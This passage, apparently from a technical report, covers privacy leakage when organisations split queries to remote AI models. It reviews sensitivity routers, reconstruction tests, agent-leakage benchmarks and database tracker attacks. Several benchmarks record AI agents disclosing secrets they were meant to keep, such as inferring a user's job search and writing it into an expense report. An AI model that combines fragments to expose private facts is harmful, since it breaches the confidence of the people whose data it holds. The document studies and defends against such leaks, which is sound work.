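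Encrypting stored text doesn't always prevent others from reading it. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026), describes a flaw in services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers could use weaker models to extract passwords, keys and hidden reasoning from encrypted blocks. They recovered thousands of private items from public logs, whose publishers presumably thought the blocks were unreadable.

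How much this matters depends on how long the secret has to last. If the firm will announce its purchase in four months, a model released a year from now will come too late to expose the plan. A patient's diagnosis or a manufacturing process may need protection for decades, and nobody can forecast what models will be able to infer that far ahead. Deleting the text after 30 days helps in both cases, provided the deletion really happens and nobody has copied the text first.

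### An observer profile

The data owner can record all this in a short profile for each observer it worries about. Here the acquiring firm has filled in two, one for its model provider and one for a thief who copies an hour of the provider's traffic. The firm assumes its contract lets the provider keep prompts for 30 days.

| Question | Model provider | Thief with one hour of traffic |
|---|---|---|
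| Which fragments can it read? | All three questions | Probably one, since the firm spreads them over a week |
| How long can it keep them? | 30 days, if it honours the contract | Indefinitely |
| What links them? | Account, API key, address, timing and wording | The same details, if the copied requests include them |
| What does it already know? | The list of 64 companies and any press rumours | The same, if it looks them up |
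| Which model can it use? | Its own best model, perhaps an unreleased one | Any public model, now or later |
| What would it gain? | Little, and it could lose customers | Money from a rival bidder or from trading shares |
| When does the secret expire? | In four months, at the announcement | In four months, at the announcement |
| How many companies still fit? | 1 | 16 |

The provider has less reason to look than a thief but would learn more if it did. The firm therefore has to decide whether it trusts the provider not to look and needs protection only against thieves. If so, spreading the questions over a week helps against a thief who gets in briefly. But none of the three breached providers in the Dragos study had noticed the theft before Dragos told them, so a thief might stay much longer than an hour. One who stays for the whole week can see as much as the provider and has more reason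 to look.

If the firm can't find out which companies lie between it and the model, it should assume that each keeps a full copy of what it sends. It should also list anyone who can read the sensitivity router's own logs, since those record what the firm chose to hold back. The firm should still profile any provider that advertises secure enclaves, which are hardware meant to hide data even from its operator. NEAR AI conceded in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder on one of its servers could have watched live requests, including those in confidential mode.

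## Routing and rewriting each query by its sensitivity

Once an organisation knows what it is protecting and from whom, it still has to decide what to do with each query. A sensitivity router automates that decision. Published designs mostly follow the same steps:

1. A detector on the trusted side marks the sensitive parts of the query, such as names, addresses and passwords.
2. The router scores the query from what the detector found.
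3. It picks a route: answer with the local model, rewrite the query and send it, or send it unchanged.
4. If the query needs rewriting, software swaps the marked parts for placeholders, or a local model rephrases the whole text. A second check may block the result.
5. When the answer comes back, the local side puts the real details in again.

Answering locally exposes nothing, but the answer is only as good as the local model. Sending the query unchanged gives the best answer and suits a question like "What is the capital of France?" Rewriting is for queries that need the stronger model but contain details that model can answer without.

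If the router misses a sensitive detail, the provider receives it. If it flags a harmless one, the answer gets worse, because the remote model receives a vaguer question or the weaker model does the work. For this reason, *P2Skill* (Ryu, Park et al., 2026) tuned its detector to favour false flags over missed details. Users notice a bad answer but usually can't see a leak, so adjusting a router in response to their complaints will tend to make it leak more.

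### Finding the sensitive details

Pattern matching finds anything with a fixed format, such as an email address or an access key. Names have no fixed format, so detectors add a model trained to recognise them. Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is a small model of this kind that runs on the user's machine. It labels a whole text in one pass, using eight categories: people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. On a standard benchmark it found 98 per cent of the personal details, and 94 per cent of what it flagged was correct.

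OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool. In the company's own example, an email about a product launch, the filter masks the names, contact details and launch date, but the masked email still reveals that a launch is coming, which may be the most sensitive fact in it. None of the filter's eight categories covers a planned product or a takeover target.

Detectors also miss some of what they are built to find. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) tested a combination of fixed patterns and Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector, on invented documents. It caught every email address and phone number but missed 12 per cent of people's names and 26 per cent of organisations' names. It also missed 80 per cent of employee numbers, but none once the researchers added a pattern for that format.

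Secrets are harder to remove from long pasted documents. Langiu (2026), in *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing*, asked a local model with 7 billion parameters to remove 3,250 planted secrets from 1,000 prompts. The model missed 420, all of them company secrets such as keys and network addresses in long server logs. A 30-billion-parameter model did worse on the hardest logs, leaking 54 per cent, while a 70-billion-parameter one leaked 1.2 per cent. Langiu recommends first running a pattern scanner, which takes little compute and suits secrets of this kind.

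### Scoring the query and adding noise

Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, give an explicit scoring rule. Each kind of entity, such as a person or a place, has a sensitivity weight w between 0 and 1, with names of people above nationalities. The risk score of a query with m entities is the sum of their weights:

R = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ

The router also checks for people's names and first-person pronouns, and if it finds either, it flags every entity in the query. It therefore flags Tokyo in "I plan to travel solo to Tokyo for three days" but not in "Which country is Tokyo located in?" The router uses a "soft" gate rather than a fixed cut-off on the score. A small trained function turns the score and the flags into a probability for each of the three routes, and the router takes the most probable one.

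On the middle route, PRISM replaces flagged entities at random in a way that satisfies differential privacy. This is a guarantee that bounds how far any output can shift an observer's belief about one input. A number ε sets its strength, and a smaller ε means more noise. If an entity could take K values, the router keeps the true one with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the others. With 50 possible cities and ε = 2, the true city survives about 13 per cent of the time. PRISM randomises each entity twice, first its category and then its value, and divides ε between the two. The cloud model writes an outline answer from the noisy prompt, and the local model completes it from the original.

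PRISM's description of how it divides ε contradicts its formula. According to the text, a name's category gets more noise. But the formula gives the category a larger share of ε, so the category gets less noise and the name itself gets more. The formula's split seems better for hiding a person.

GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave PRISM's answers 6.88 out of 10, compared with 8.14 for sending everything to the cloud and 5.09 for answering everything locally. Zhan and colleagues measured quality, speed and energy use but not leakage. Ryu and colleagues later ran the official code on PRISM's own test prompts and found that 63 per cent of the names and card digits they had marked still reached the cloud. They were comparing PRISM with their own system, but so much leakage is hard to explain by a biased comparison.

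Zhan and colleagues recognise that separate records can combine. In their example, one record describes a person with a masked name who owns a black dog and walks after dinner, and another describes the owner of the black dog throwing out rubbish on Tuesdays. Anyone who knows whose dog it is can connect the two and learn that person's routine. They propose their noise as the remedy, but it applies only to entities that the detector finds, and a detector of names and places would probably miss a black dog.

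### Letting a local model write the prompt

In PAPILLON, which Li and colleagues built, the local model writes the outgoing prompt and merges the reply with the original query, without a separate score. To find good instructions for the local model, they ran an automatic search of 200 trials that rewarded answer quality and well-formed prompts and penalised leaks.

With the best local model, the final answer was at least as good as the original ChatGPT or GPT-4 answer for 85.5 per cent of queries, according to a judge model. On average, 7.5 per cent of a query's listed private details appeared in the outgoing prompt. The quality figure needs some context:

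| Method | Queries with quality preserved | Private details sent |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model, original query | 88.2% | 100% |
| PAPILLON | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Local model alone | 81.5% | 0% |
| Remote model, redacted query | 77.2% | 0% |

PAPILLON did four percentage points better than the local model alone, while plain redaction did worse than the local model. Leakage depended heavily on the local model, ranging from 7.5 to 39.3 per cent across the six that Li and colleagues tried. One of these models protected people's names better than company names, and protected private details less well when they were in a text that the user wanted translated.

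Ryu and colleagues compared PAPILLON with their own router using three smaller local models. PAPILLON leaked between 26 and 79 per cent of the marked details in real user queries, and their router leaked between 16 and 28 per cent. But with all three models, answering every query locally preserved quality more often than their router did. An organisation should run this comparison on its own queries before building a router, because the local model may already be good enough. The tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the remote model, so they may understate the benefit of using a current one.

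### Sending only what the task needs

Whether a detail should leave the machine often depends on the question. A peanut allergy is relevant to a request for hiking snacks but not to a request for a script to rename files. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) builds on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately for its context. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it is shared. Huang and colleagues reduce this to one test, sending a detail only if the remote model needs it for the task.

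They labelled the details in 3,167 queries as essential or non-essential and trained a small model to rewrite queries accordingly. During training, a rewrite scores −1 if any non-essential detail survives. Otherwise its score is

ρ^α × L

where ρ is the share of essential details it keeps, α is a number between 0 and 1 that gives extra credit for the first few, and L is a penalty for excess length. Both parts of the score matter. When the researchers removed the privacy penalty, the share of general queries that leaked rose from 8 to 50 per cent. When they removed the reward for essential details, the model kept only 30 per cent of those in medical queries, down from 71.

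The method helped most on hard questions. One local model answered 47 per cent of medical exam questions correctly by itself and 62 per cent with the remote model's help. The remote model, used without protection, answered 80 per cent correctly.

The 8 per cent figure counts only details that someone had labelled in advance. A second model checked for other kinds of leak and found at least one in 68 per cent of the rewrites. In 40 per cent, the remaining clues could together identify somebody, compared with 51 per cent for PAPILLON. The second model was small, so the exact shares are uncertain, but checking clues one by one clearly misses those that combine within a query. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method is weak against linking across queries.

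### Removing what earlier tasks left behind

An AI agent that remembers past work can also leak stored information by adding it to a new request because it seems useful. For example, the agent might include a user's free hours, shared to arrange a client meeting, in a restaurant booking. Seeam, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a filter for this problem in *PRIVSCOPE*.

PrivScope splits the outgoing message into details and records whether each came from the current request, stored information or an unknown source. It keeps account numbers and contact details in a table on the user's device. A local model then assesses the remaining details together and selects the ones the remote model needs. Details from an unknown source never go out, and stored details can go out only if the user's request explicitly depends on them, as when the user asks to avoid a previous dentist.

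The filter also makes the details it keeps less specific. An exact address can become a neighbourhood, a city or a region, and "tooth pain" can become "dental concern". The researchers try sample tasks in advance to find the vaguest wording that still works. After the remote model suggests some dentists, the local side ranks them using the exact address.

In 100 medical-booking tasks, an attacker model given only the outgoing message recovered 23 per cent of the private values with PrivScope, compared with 64 per cent without protection. With GPT-4o-mini as the remote model, the task success rate fell only from 87 to 82 per cent. However, 88 per cent of the messages still revealed at least one private fact, down from 96 per cent. PrivScope considers how details combine within one message, which is better than checking them separately, but it does not account for what earlier messages disclosed.

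### Eight techniques on the same benchmark

Agyemang and colleagues compared eight forms of protection on 1,300 invented samples with 4,014 labeled sensitive details. They tested four directly: answering locally, redacting with placeholders, rephrasing with a local model, and replacing random words with similar ones. The other four were secure enclaves, split inference, computing on encrypted data, and dividing the input among several servers. They mostly used simplified stand-ins for these, so the results are weak evidence of how well such systems work.

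The best practical combination answered easy requests locally, then redacted and rephrased the rest. The researchers counted a detail as leaked if an outgoing request contained it word for word or contained at least four consecutive characters of it.

| Type of text | Samples | Requests answered locally | Details leaked, out of all details | Details leaked, out of those in requests sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
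| Prose with personal data | 500 | 94.4% | 0.6% | about 10% |
| Configuration files with passwords and keys | 300 | 74.7% | 6.4% | about 26% |
| Text that identifies people indirectly | 200 | 54.0% | 43.6% | about 93% |
| Proprietary code | 300 | 38.0% | 31.3% | about 52% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. Local routing alone left 6.3 per cent of the personal details exposed, all in the requests that were sent out. If the full combination sent out the same requests, its overall leak of 0.6 per cent means that redaction and rephrasing missed about a tenth of the details in them.

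So the impressive 0.6 per cent comes largely from keeping requests local. The router also sorted requests by difficulty rather than sensitivity. It kept 94 per cent of the personal prose local because the samples came from simple templates, which made them easy to handle. A firm whose sensitive questions are also its hard ones shouldn't expect a similar result.

Redaction alone added less than 50 milliseconds, while rephrasing took about two seconds. Random word swaps barely helped. In small tests, a judge model preferred the answer to the unredacted prompt at least three-quarters of the time, so redaction noticeably lowered answer quality.

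More importantly for aggregation, the leak rates measure only surviving text, so they miss what a reader can infer. If a rewrite replaces "Walmart" with "the largest American retailer", the detail counts as protected although a reader could easily identify the company. The rates can also overstate leakage, because a shared common word can count as a leak.

Agyemang and colleagues therefore used a small model to classify whether 20 of the indirect samples still identified the same person or organisation. It classified 95 per cent as identifying after redaction and 100 per cent after rephrasing. This probably overstates the risk, because the model was given the correct answer with the text, whereas a real observer would have to work it out. But the word-for-word count is far too optimistic. The best combination leaked nothing from these samples by that measure, and one of the paper's rules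 for choosing a technique relies on it. Elsewhere the paper sensibly recommends an enclave for such text.

### Three queries that pass

All these designs evaluate each query or message separately. Suppose the firm that wants to buy one of 64 companies installs a good router. Its target is a South Korean shipbuilder worth about $2 billion, and over a week the firm asks the three questions below.

| Query | What the remote model needs | Companies that fit everything sent so far |
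|---|---|---|
| What terms are standard in a contract to buy a shipbuilder? | Sector | 16 |
| Which merger filings does South Korea require? | Country | 4 |
| How do buyers usually finance a $2 billion purchase? | Size | 1 |

A personal-data detector finds little to remove. The only named entity is South Korea, and PRISM's rule doesn't flag it because there is no first-person pronoun, just as it doesn't flag Tokyo in the geography question. PAPILLON's leakage score counts listed details, and there are none here. Under the contextual-integrity test, each detail should be sent because the answer depends on it. Replacing "South Korea" with "Asia" would make the second answer useless.

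If the firm's agent added "for the shipbuilder we discussed on Monday" to the second question, PrivScope would remove that phrase and stop one query from disclosing two clues. But the observer would already have the shipbuilder clue from Monday's question.

Seeam and colleagues argue that sending a vague version of a detail and then a more precise one reveals essentially no more than the precise version alone. This is true of a region, a city and a neighbourhood, because the neighbourhood implies the other two. But a company's sector, country and size don't imply one another, so each adds new information.

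Giving the router the firm's written policy doesn't solve the problem either. If the local check that Ramírez and colleagues use enforced a ban on disclosing any two of sector, country and size, all three queries would pass, because each discloses only one of them.

Some routers could make this leakage worse. If the firm put all three questions in one prompt, a careful checker might notice that together they identify the target. Ryu and colleagues' router splits a prompt with independent questions into separate tasks and flags each one individually, so the questions would not be checked together. Langiu proposes a local model that monitors the whole conversation for clues that build up, but supports that part of the design only with a theoretical projection.

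Routers are still useful. They are cheap, need no cooperation from the provider, and keep many passwords, names and account numbers from being sent out in plain text. They may be all the protection an organisation needs for unrelated one-off queries. An observer has little to combine when someone asks for help with a cover letter today and a tax form next month, provided the router removes the details that identify them.

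However, a router without a history can't distinguish such queries from the acquiring firm's three. Agyemang and colleagues' software deletes its table of placeholders and real values after every request, because a saved copy could itself leak. This is sensible, but it means the router has no record of the firm's first two questions when the third arrives.

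## Testing whether harmless fragments add up

The acquiring firm can find out what its three questions reveal together by running a reconstruction test, in which an attacker sees only the outgoing fragments. To measure aggregation leakage, the firm also has to test the attacker with each fragment alone and with no fragments. Most published experiments skip at least one of these comparisons, which makes their leakage rates hard to interpret.

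### Running the test

1. Write down each protected fact, and what counts as recovering it, before anyone looks at the fragments.
2. Collect everything the task sent out, in order and exactly as the observer would receive it.
3. Ask the attacker for the protected fact with no fragments, only the background knowledge in the observer profile.
4. Ask again with each fragment by itself, starting afresh each time.
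5. Ask once more with all the fragments together.

The attacker gets the same question and the same background knowledge every time. Models vary in their answers, so each step needs many runs. If A is the share of runs in which the attacker succeeds, then

aggregation leakage = A(all fragments) − max[A(none), A(F₁), …, A(Fₙ)]

With one guess per run, an ideal attacker would get these scores for the firm's three questions:

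| What the attacker receives | Companies that fit | Chance of naming the target |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge only | 64 | 1.6% |
| Any one question | 16 | 6.3% |
| All three questions | 1 | 100% |

The aggregation leakage is about 94 percentage points. The firm can also leave out one question at a time to see how much withholding it would reduce the attacker's success. Here, the success rate would fall from 100 to 25 per cent.

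The gain alone can miss a serious leak. If one question had named the shipbuilder, the attacker would score 100 per cent on that fragment and the gain from combining fragments would be zero. A better router could stop that leak. A task with several protected facts needs a separate calculation for each, because different fragments may reveal different facts.

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used similar controls in MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 invented cases about AI agents that remember past sessions. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A public directory in a third session shows that the code stands for a counselling programme. Three checking models had to agree that no single session revealed the secret, and at least two had to recover it from the full history. An agent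 then did an ordinary task, such as writing a packing list for the appointment. The agent never stated the secret when it had no history, but it did in 22.9 per cent of cases when it had the full history.

Yang and colleagues also tested linkage. In 207 of the cases, they replaced the names and identifiers that tied the sessions to one person but left the service, place and date visible. Disclosure fell from 25.6 to 8.7 per cent. The acquiring firm could run the same comparison by removing "Project Heron" from its questions and testing them again.

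### What distorts the score

Tests with a weak attacker usually underestimate how much more the fragments reveal together than separately, because combining fragments is harder than reading one. Tests with an attacker that isn't trying to recover the secrets have the same problem. In MemJoin, at least two checking models could recover every secret when asked to, but the agent disclosed fewer than a quarter of them during ordinary work.

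The strongest attackers are models that outside companies run. If the firm sent one of them all its fragments and asked for the secret, the test would leak more than the task did. The firm can instead run a practice version of the task with invented companies and give the resulting fragments to the best model available.

A leading question helps the attacker and can distort the measured gain. If the tester asks which South Korean company the firm wants to buy, the attacker can guess correctly 6.3 per cent of the time with no fragments and 25 per cent of the time with the best single one, so the measured gain falls from 94 to 75 points. A leading question can also inflate the gain if it points the attacker to a connection it would otherwise have missed. Even "Which company does the firm plan to buy?" reveals that a purchase is planned. It is therefore worth running the test twice, once with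 the question and once with an open request to list whatever the attacker can infer from the fragments.

The number of guesses also affects the measured gain. If the tester counts a success whenever any of the three single-question attempts is right, the attacker gets three guesses instead of one, so its score rises from 6.3 to about 18 per cent and the gain shrinks.

Without a baseline run that leaves out the fragments, correct guesses are counted as leaks. In *HEAMS* (2026), a benchmark of agent memory, agents with no stored information disclosed 1.2 per cent of the details they were supposed to withhold, presumably by guessing or inferring them from the task. When given the information directly, they disclosed 50.8 per cent. Subtracting the baseline makes little difference there, but for a yes-or-no secret, where a random guess is right half the time, it would remove 50 percentage points.

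### A research agent's web searches

MosaicLeaks (Gurung et al., May 2026) is the published experiment closest to a split task. It tests research agents that can read a company's private files but must also search the public web. The agent stands in for the trusted model, and its web searches are the fragments. The attacker could be the search provider or anyone who logs the traffic.

Each of the 1,001 tasks is a chain of two to seven questions, and the answer to one becomes part of a later one. One chain, for example, asks what share of a healthcare company's systems had moved to the cloud by early 2025, in which month it reached that milestone, and which technology company disclosed a state-backed attack in January 2024. The first two answers are in private files and the third is on the web. The private files belong to three invented companies. When a question linked two documents, Gurung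 and colleagues kept it only if a model's trial searches contained the linking detail. This filter makes leaks more likely than in ordinary work, so the results don't show how often real agents leak.

The attacker, a model called StepFun-3.5-Flash, reads all of a task's web searches in order but sees nothing else. It tries to learn three kinds of information:

- Intent leakage means that it can predict a question the agent is researching.
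- Answer leakage means that it can answer a private question about the company when given the question.
- Full-information leakage means that it can state a true private fact without a question to guide it.

The main measure, privacy leakage, is the share of tasks in which the attacker gets at least one private answer or fact fully or partly right, not counting intent.

Across six models without special training, privacy leakage ranged from 9.7 to 42.9 per cent. Gemma4-31B leaked the least and also solved the most chains, so doing the research well doesn't require leaking more.

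Gurung and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in two ways. One rewarded it only for progress on the task, such as finding the right document. The other also penalised leaks. They tested both versions on 344 chains about a company that the training had not covered:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Chains solved | Privacy leakage | Intent leakage | Web searches per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
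| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% | 51.1% | 3.8 |
| Trained for success | 59.3% | 51.8% | 63.5% | 7.4 |
| Trained for success and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 24.2% | 5.1 |

Training for success alone made the model search more, which gave the attacker more to read. The privacy-trained version also searched more than the original, so its lower leakage must have come from what the searches contained. It named the company in 16.8 per cent of its searches, down from 42.9, and included a percentage figure in 5.3 per cent, down from 17.3. In the cloud example, the original searched for the company's migration announcement by name, while the privacy-trained version looked up trends in healthcare cloud migration.

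### How the training penalises leaks

The penalty relies on a small classifier, built from 26,734 lists of searches that StepFun had already judged. The classifier estimates the probability P that a list leaks private information. Because the agent sends its searches in batches, Gurung and colleagues calculate two costs for each new batch w:

direct cost = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

cumulative cost = max(0, P(W) − max[P(W without w), 0.5])

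W is the set of recent searches, including the new batch. The agent's reward falls by the larger of the two penalties. Suppose the earlier searches score 0.4 and the new batch scores 0.3, but together they score 0.9. The direct penalty is 0 because the batch looks harmless alone, while the cumulative penalty is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the earlier searches had scored 0.8, the cumulative penalty would be only 0.1. The cumulative penalty works like the conditional terms in the chain rule.

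But W goes back only as far as the previous question in the chain. If the agent reveals half of a secret on the first question and the other half on the fourth, the cumulative cost doesn't account for the combination. On test data, the classifier missed about a quarter of the leaking lists, and more than a third of the lists it flagged didn't leak.

### Cheaper remedies

Gurung and colleagues also tried adding a warning to the agent's instructions that outsiders might see its web searches. The effect varied widely:

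| Model | Leakage without warning | Leakage with warning | Chains solved without warning | Chains solved with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 9.7% | 1.9% | 63.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.0% | 25.5% | 48.7% | 44.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.9% | 34.8% | 52.4% | 58.3% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 39.6% | 39.9% | 51.4% | 51.6% |

The warning seems to work mainly by making agents search the web less, not by making them word their searches more carefully. For example, Qwen3-4B went from 3.8 searches per chain to 3.2. The benefit is often small because the remaining searches can still contain the secret. Gurung and colleagues don't establish why some models responded to the warning much more than others.

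Simple redaction did better. Software removed the company's name from each web search, along with any named entity, such as a person or organisation, that the agent had already seen in the private files. This cut leakage from 34.0 to 11.6 per cent with the original Qwen3-4B, while leaving its success rate almost unchanged, and from 6.5 to 2.0 per cent with the privacy-trained version. An organisation that can't retrain its agent could start with redaction.

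### A stronger attacker

Gurung and colleagues reran the evaluation on 100 test chains with Opus 4.7, a more capable model, as both attacker and judge. Privacy leakage rose for every version: from 38.3 to 52.0 per cent for the original, from 49.7 to 75.7 per cent for the version trained for success, and from 7.3 to 14.3 per cent for the one trained for privacy. The versions ranked in the same order, so the privacy training still helped, but the headline figure of 6.5 per cent understates leakage to a capable observer.

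Intent leakage changed much more, rising from 19.0 to 75.7 per cent for the privacy-trained version. This would matter a great deal to the acquiring firm, since the subject of its research is the secret. By contrast, Opus scored slightly lower than StepFun at answering private questions for two of the three versions. Because Opus replaced both the attacker and the judge, it is unclear how much of the change comes from better inference and how much from different marking.

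### Total leakage or aggregation leakage

MosaicLeaks does not separate aggregation leakage from what single searches reveal. Gurung and colleagues report no score for an attacker that sees no searches or only one at a time. They also instruct the attacker to count secrets that a single search reveals. The 34.0 per cent is therefore total leakage, and the published results do not show how much of it comes from combining searches.

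Some of the leakage clearly comes from single searches rather than combinations of harmless fragments. The version trained for success put the healthcare company's name and its "70% completion milestone" in the same search. Even the paper's worked example of mosaic leakage includes a search that names the company and states the secret, a 15% reduction in consultation time.

The nearest substitute is a comparison of the two penalties. Training with only the direct penalty left 15.1 per cent leakage, and training with only the penalty on extra leakage from combining batches left 14.5 per cent. Using both left 6.5 per cent. This suggests that leakage builds up across batches. However, one batch can contain several searches, so the direct penalty also covers some combinations, and each figure comes from a single training run.

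A run without searches would also have exposed a flaw in the attacker's instructions. At least two of their worked examples contain real answers from the private set: the number of job applications a grocer received in one quarter, and the healthcare company's training expenses in another. The attacker could copy these without reading any searches. Two answers out of 3,686 can hardly change the results, but the same mistake could ruin a firm's own test if it had only one or two protected facts.

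The experiment is also limited to three companies, one agent design, and trained models with at most 7 billion parameters. The attacker sees every search for one task and nothing else, whereas a real observer might miss some searches or have to separate them from other people's. A split task would also send a model longer prompts than these searches, and Gurung and colleagues did not test whether longer prompts leak more.

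### When the agent's own answer leaks

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, studied agents that combine results from several tools and disclose a secret in the final answer. In their example, an agent preparing an expense report for the user's manager finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch appointment, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter and a web search about non-compete agreements. The agent then writes in the report that the user may be looking for another job.

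The TOP-Bench benchmark contains 1,000 invented cases in which the agent needs results from two to five tools to do a harmless task. Judge models confirmed that no single result supported the secret but that the results together did, a check MosaicLeaks lacks. Six models completed 98.0 per cent of the tasks on average and disclosed the secret in 88.6 per cent. The leakage rate rose from 78.7 per cent when the task needed two results to 93.4 per cent when it needed five. The best of three privacy instructions lowered leakage by only about three percentage points when the models answered without extended reasoning. Training reduced one model's leakage rate from 78.4 to 64.8 per cent on a separate set of cases.

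Qiao and colleagues warn that these rates don't estimate how often such leaks happen in practice. Some of the secrets are also hard to take seriously. In one fully documented case, the secret is that a person "has packet addressing signals in a network communication trace", and a model leaked it by describing the records the user had asked it to compare.

TOP-Bench is only analogous to a split task, because its agent is allowed to see every piece and the leak occurs when the agent's answer reaches the wrong reader. MemJoin is also only analogous, because it tests what an agent discloses from information it already holds. TOP-Bench does point to a related danger, though: a trusted model that has read everything might draw the sensitive conclusion itself and include it in one outgoing prompt. A check on that prompt alone could catch this.

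### When disclosures accumulate

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) measured how direct disclosures build up across tasks. They invented 10 people with an average of 147 personal details each, and asked models to write messages on their behalf to recipients such as doctors, employers and landlords. A detail counts as a violation if the model ever reveals it in a task where it doesn't belong. For GPT-5, violations rose from 0.1 per cent of details after one task to 9.6 per cent after 40. When the researchers ran each prompt five times, the figure reached 25.1 per cent.

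This count never falls, because a revealed detail stays on the list. If a model reveals a detail with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent, that chance is about 33 per cent after 40 attempts. A leakage rate measured on single prompts is therefore a poor guide to leakage over a long history.

But *CIMemories* doesn't test whether harmless details combine to reveal something else, so it is another analogy. Its messages also go to different people, whereas in a split task every slip usually reaches the same provider. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) did not use the *CIMemories* data in its main experiments, partly because the public release lacks many of the labels needed to reproduce the results. Training may limit the build-up. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports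 that Qwen3-4B reached about 26 per cent after 48 tasks, while a version trained to judge what each task requires stayed below 5 per cent.

### When the attacker chooses the questions

The experiment by Patil and colleagues, in which customer numbers link separate tables, is closer to a split task because an outsider combines the pieces. In each of the 119 scenarios, the agents can answer the attacker's questions or refuse. The researchers give the attacker a correct plan for what to ask, so the results approximate a worst case. The main difference is that this attacker chooses its questions, while the observer of a split task usually only reads what arrives. A cloud model that asks the local side for more details would be in a position similar to the attacker's.

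Patil and colleagues compared defences by how often they stopped the attacker from learning anything about the secret, and how often a harmless question that also required several agents still succeeded. Each cell below gives the two percentages in that order:

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
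| Adding a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Adding the list and earlier questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Estimating what the attacker knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Several votes by one agent | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Votes by all agents, with shared histories | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

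The first row overstates how well the two weaker models defended against attacks. Qwen3-32B stopped 31.1 per cent of attacks, but the same share of harmless questions also failed. Many of the blocked attacks therefore probably failed because of the attacker's mistakes rather than a successful defence.

In the last two rows, a single vote to refuse blocks an answer. Sharing histories among the agents gave Gemini the best average of the two percentages, at 79.8. For the other two models, another defence did slightly better. Estimating the attacker's aims blocked most attacks but also stopped many harmless questions.

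The effect of giving each agent its own record of earlier questions depended on the model. GPT-5 blocked 75.9 per cent of attacks when it had only the list of sensitive combinations, and 92.1 per cent when it also had the record. Gemini improved by about five points, and Qwen3-32B did worse. An organisation that adds a history to its router should therefore test whether the model reading it can work out what the earlier questions reveal.

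## Checking each query against earlier ones: database inference control

Database designers started comparing new queries with old ones in the 1970s. They were working on statistical databases, which gave users totals, counts and averages but were supposed to hide individual records. In a hospital, for example, a doctor could open a patient's file, while a researcher could only ask how many patients had a given condition. But a total depends on every record in it, so someone with enough totals can sometimes work out one person's record. Adam and Wortmann (1989), in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, repeat a report that in 1963 the US Census Bureau gave the American Medical Association statistics on 188 Illinois doctors. The figures covered so many categories, specialties and areas that readers could identify individual doctors.

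Database inference control guards against an adversary who asks questions and combines the answers. The observer of a split task instead combines the questions. Both settings require deciding whether a disclosure that is harmless alone would reveal a secret when combined with earlier ones.

### The difference attack

The obvious safeguard is a minimum group size, but a user can get around it by combining queries. Suppose a company's database rejects any query about fewer than five people. A user asks for the total salary of the six people in one department and gets 480,000. The user then asks for the total of the five who are not managers and gets 390,000. The database allows both queries, and subtracting the second total from the first shows that the manager earns 90,000.

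Very large groups are also a problem, because a user could find one person's value by subtracting the total for everyone else from the total for everyone. Designers therefore set an upper limit too. If a database holds n records and the minimum is k, it answers only queries that cover between k and n − k people. In a company of 100, these limits don't protect the manager, since groups of five and six are both allowed.

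The firm that wants to buy one of 64 companies started with the same kind of rule, requiring each query to leave at least 10 candidates.

### The general tracker

A difference attack needs two suitable groups for each victim. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that a single group can serve for everybody in the database. Write q(X) for the total over the people who fit description X. Let C describe the victim, and let T, the tracker, be any group with between 2k and n − 2k members. Then

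q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T)

Everyone is either in T or outside it, so the last two terms add up to the total for the whole database. The first two terms also cover everyone, but they count the people in C twice because both groups include them. Subtracting the last two terms from the first two leaves the total for C.

All four queries pass the size limits. C has fewer than k members, because otherwise the user could have asked about it directly. Adding C to T therefore gives a group of at least 2k and fewer than (n − 2k) + k = n − k people. The group outside T also has between 2k and n − 2k members, so adding C to it stays within the limits too.

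Denning and colleagues give an example with 12 university employees and a minimum group size of two, so the system answers queries about two to ten people. A user wants the salary of Dodd, the only woman who is a computer science professor. The seven men can serve as the tracker, which needs four to eight members.

| Query | People covered | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Dodd or any man | 8 | $119,000 |
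| Dodd or any woman | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |

Subtracting the sum of the last two totals from the sum of the first two gives $15,000, Dodd's salary. Dodd is already one of the women, so adding her doesn't change their total, and the method reduces to a difference attack here. But the user can reuse the same tracker for the next victim, man or woman, by changing only C.

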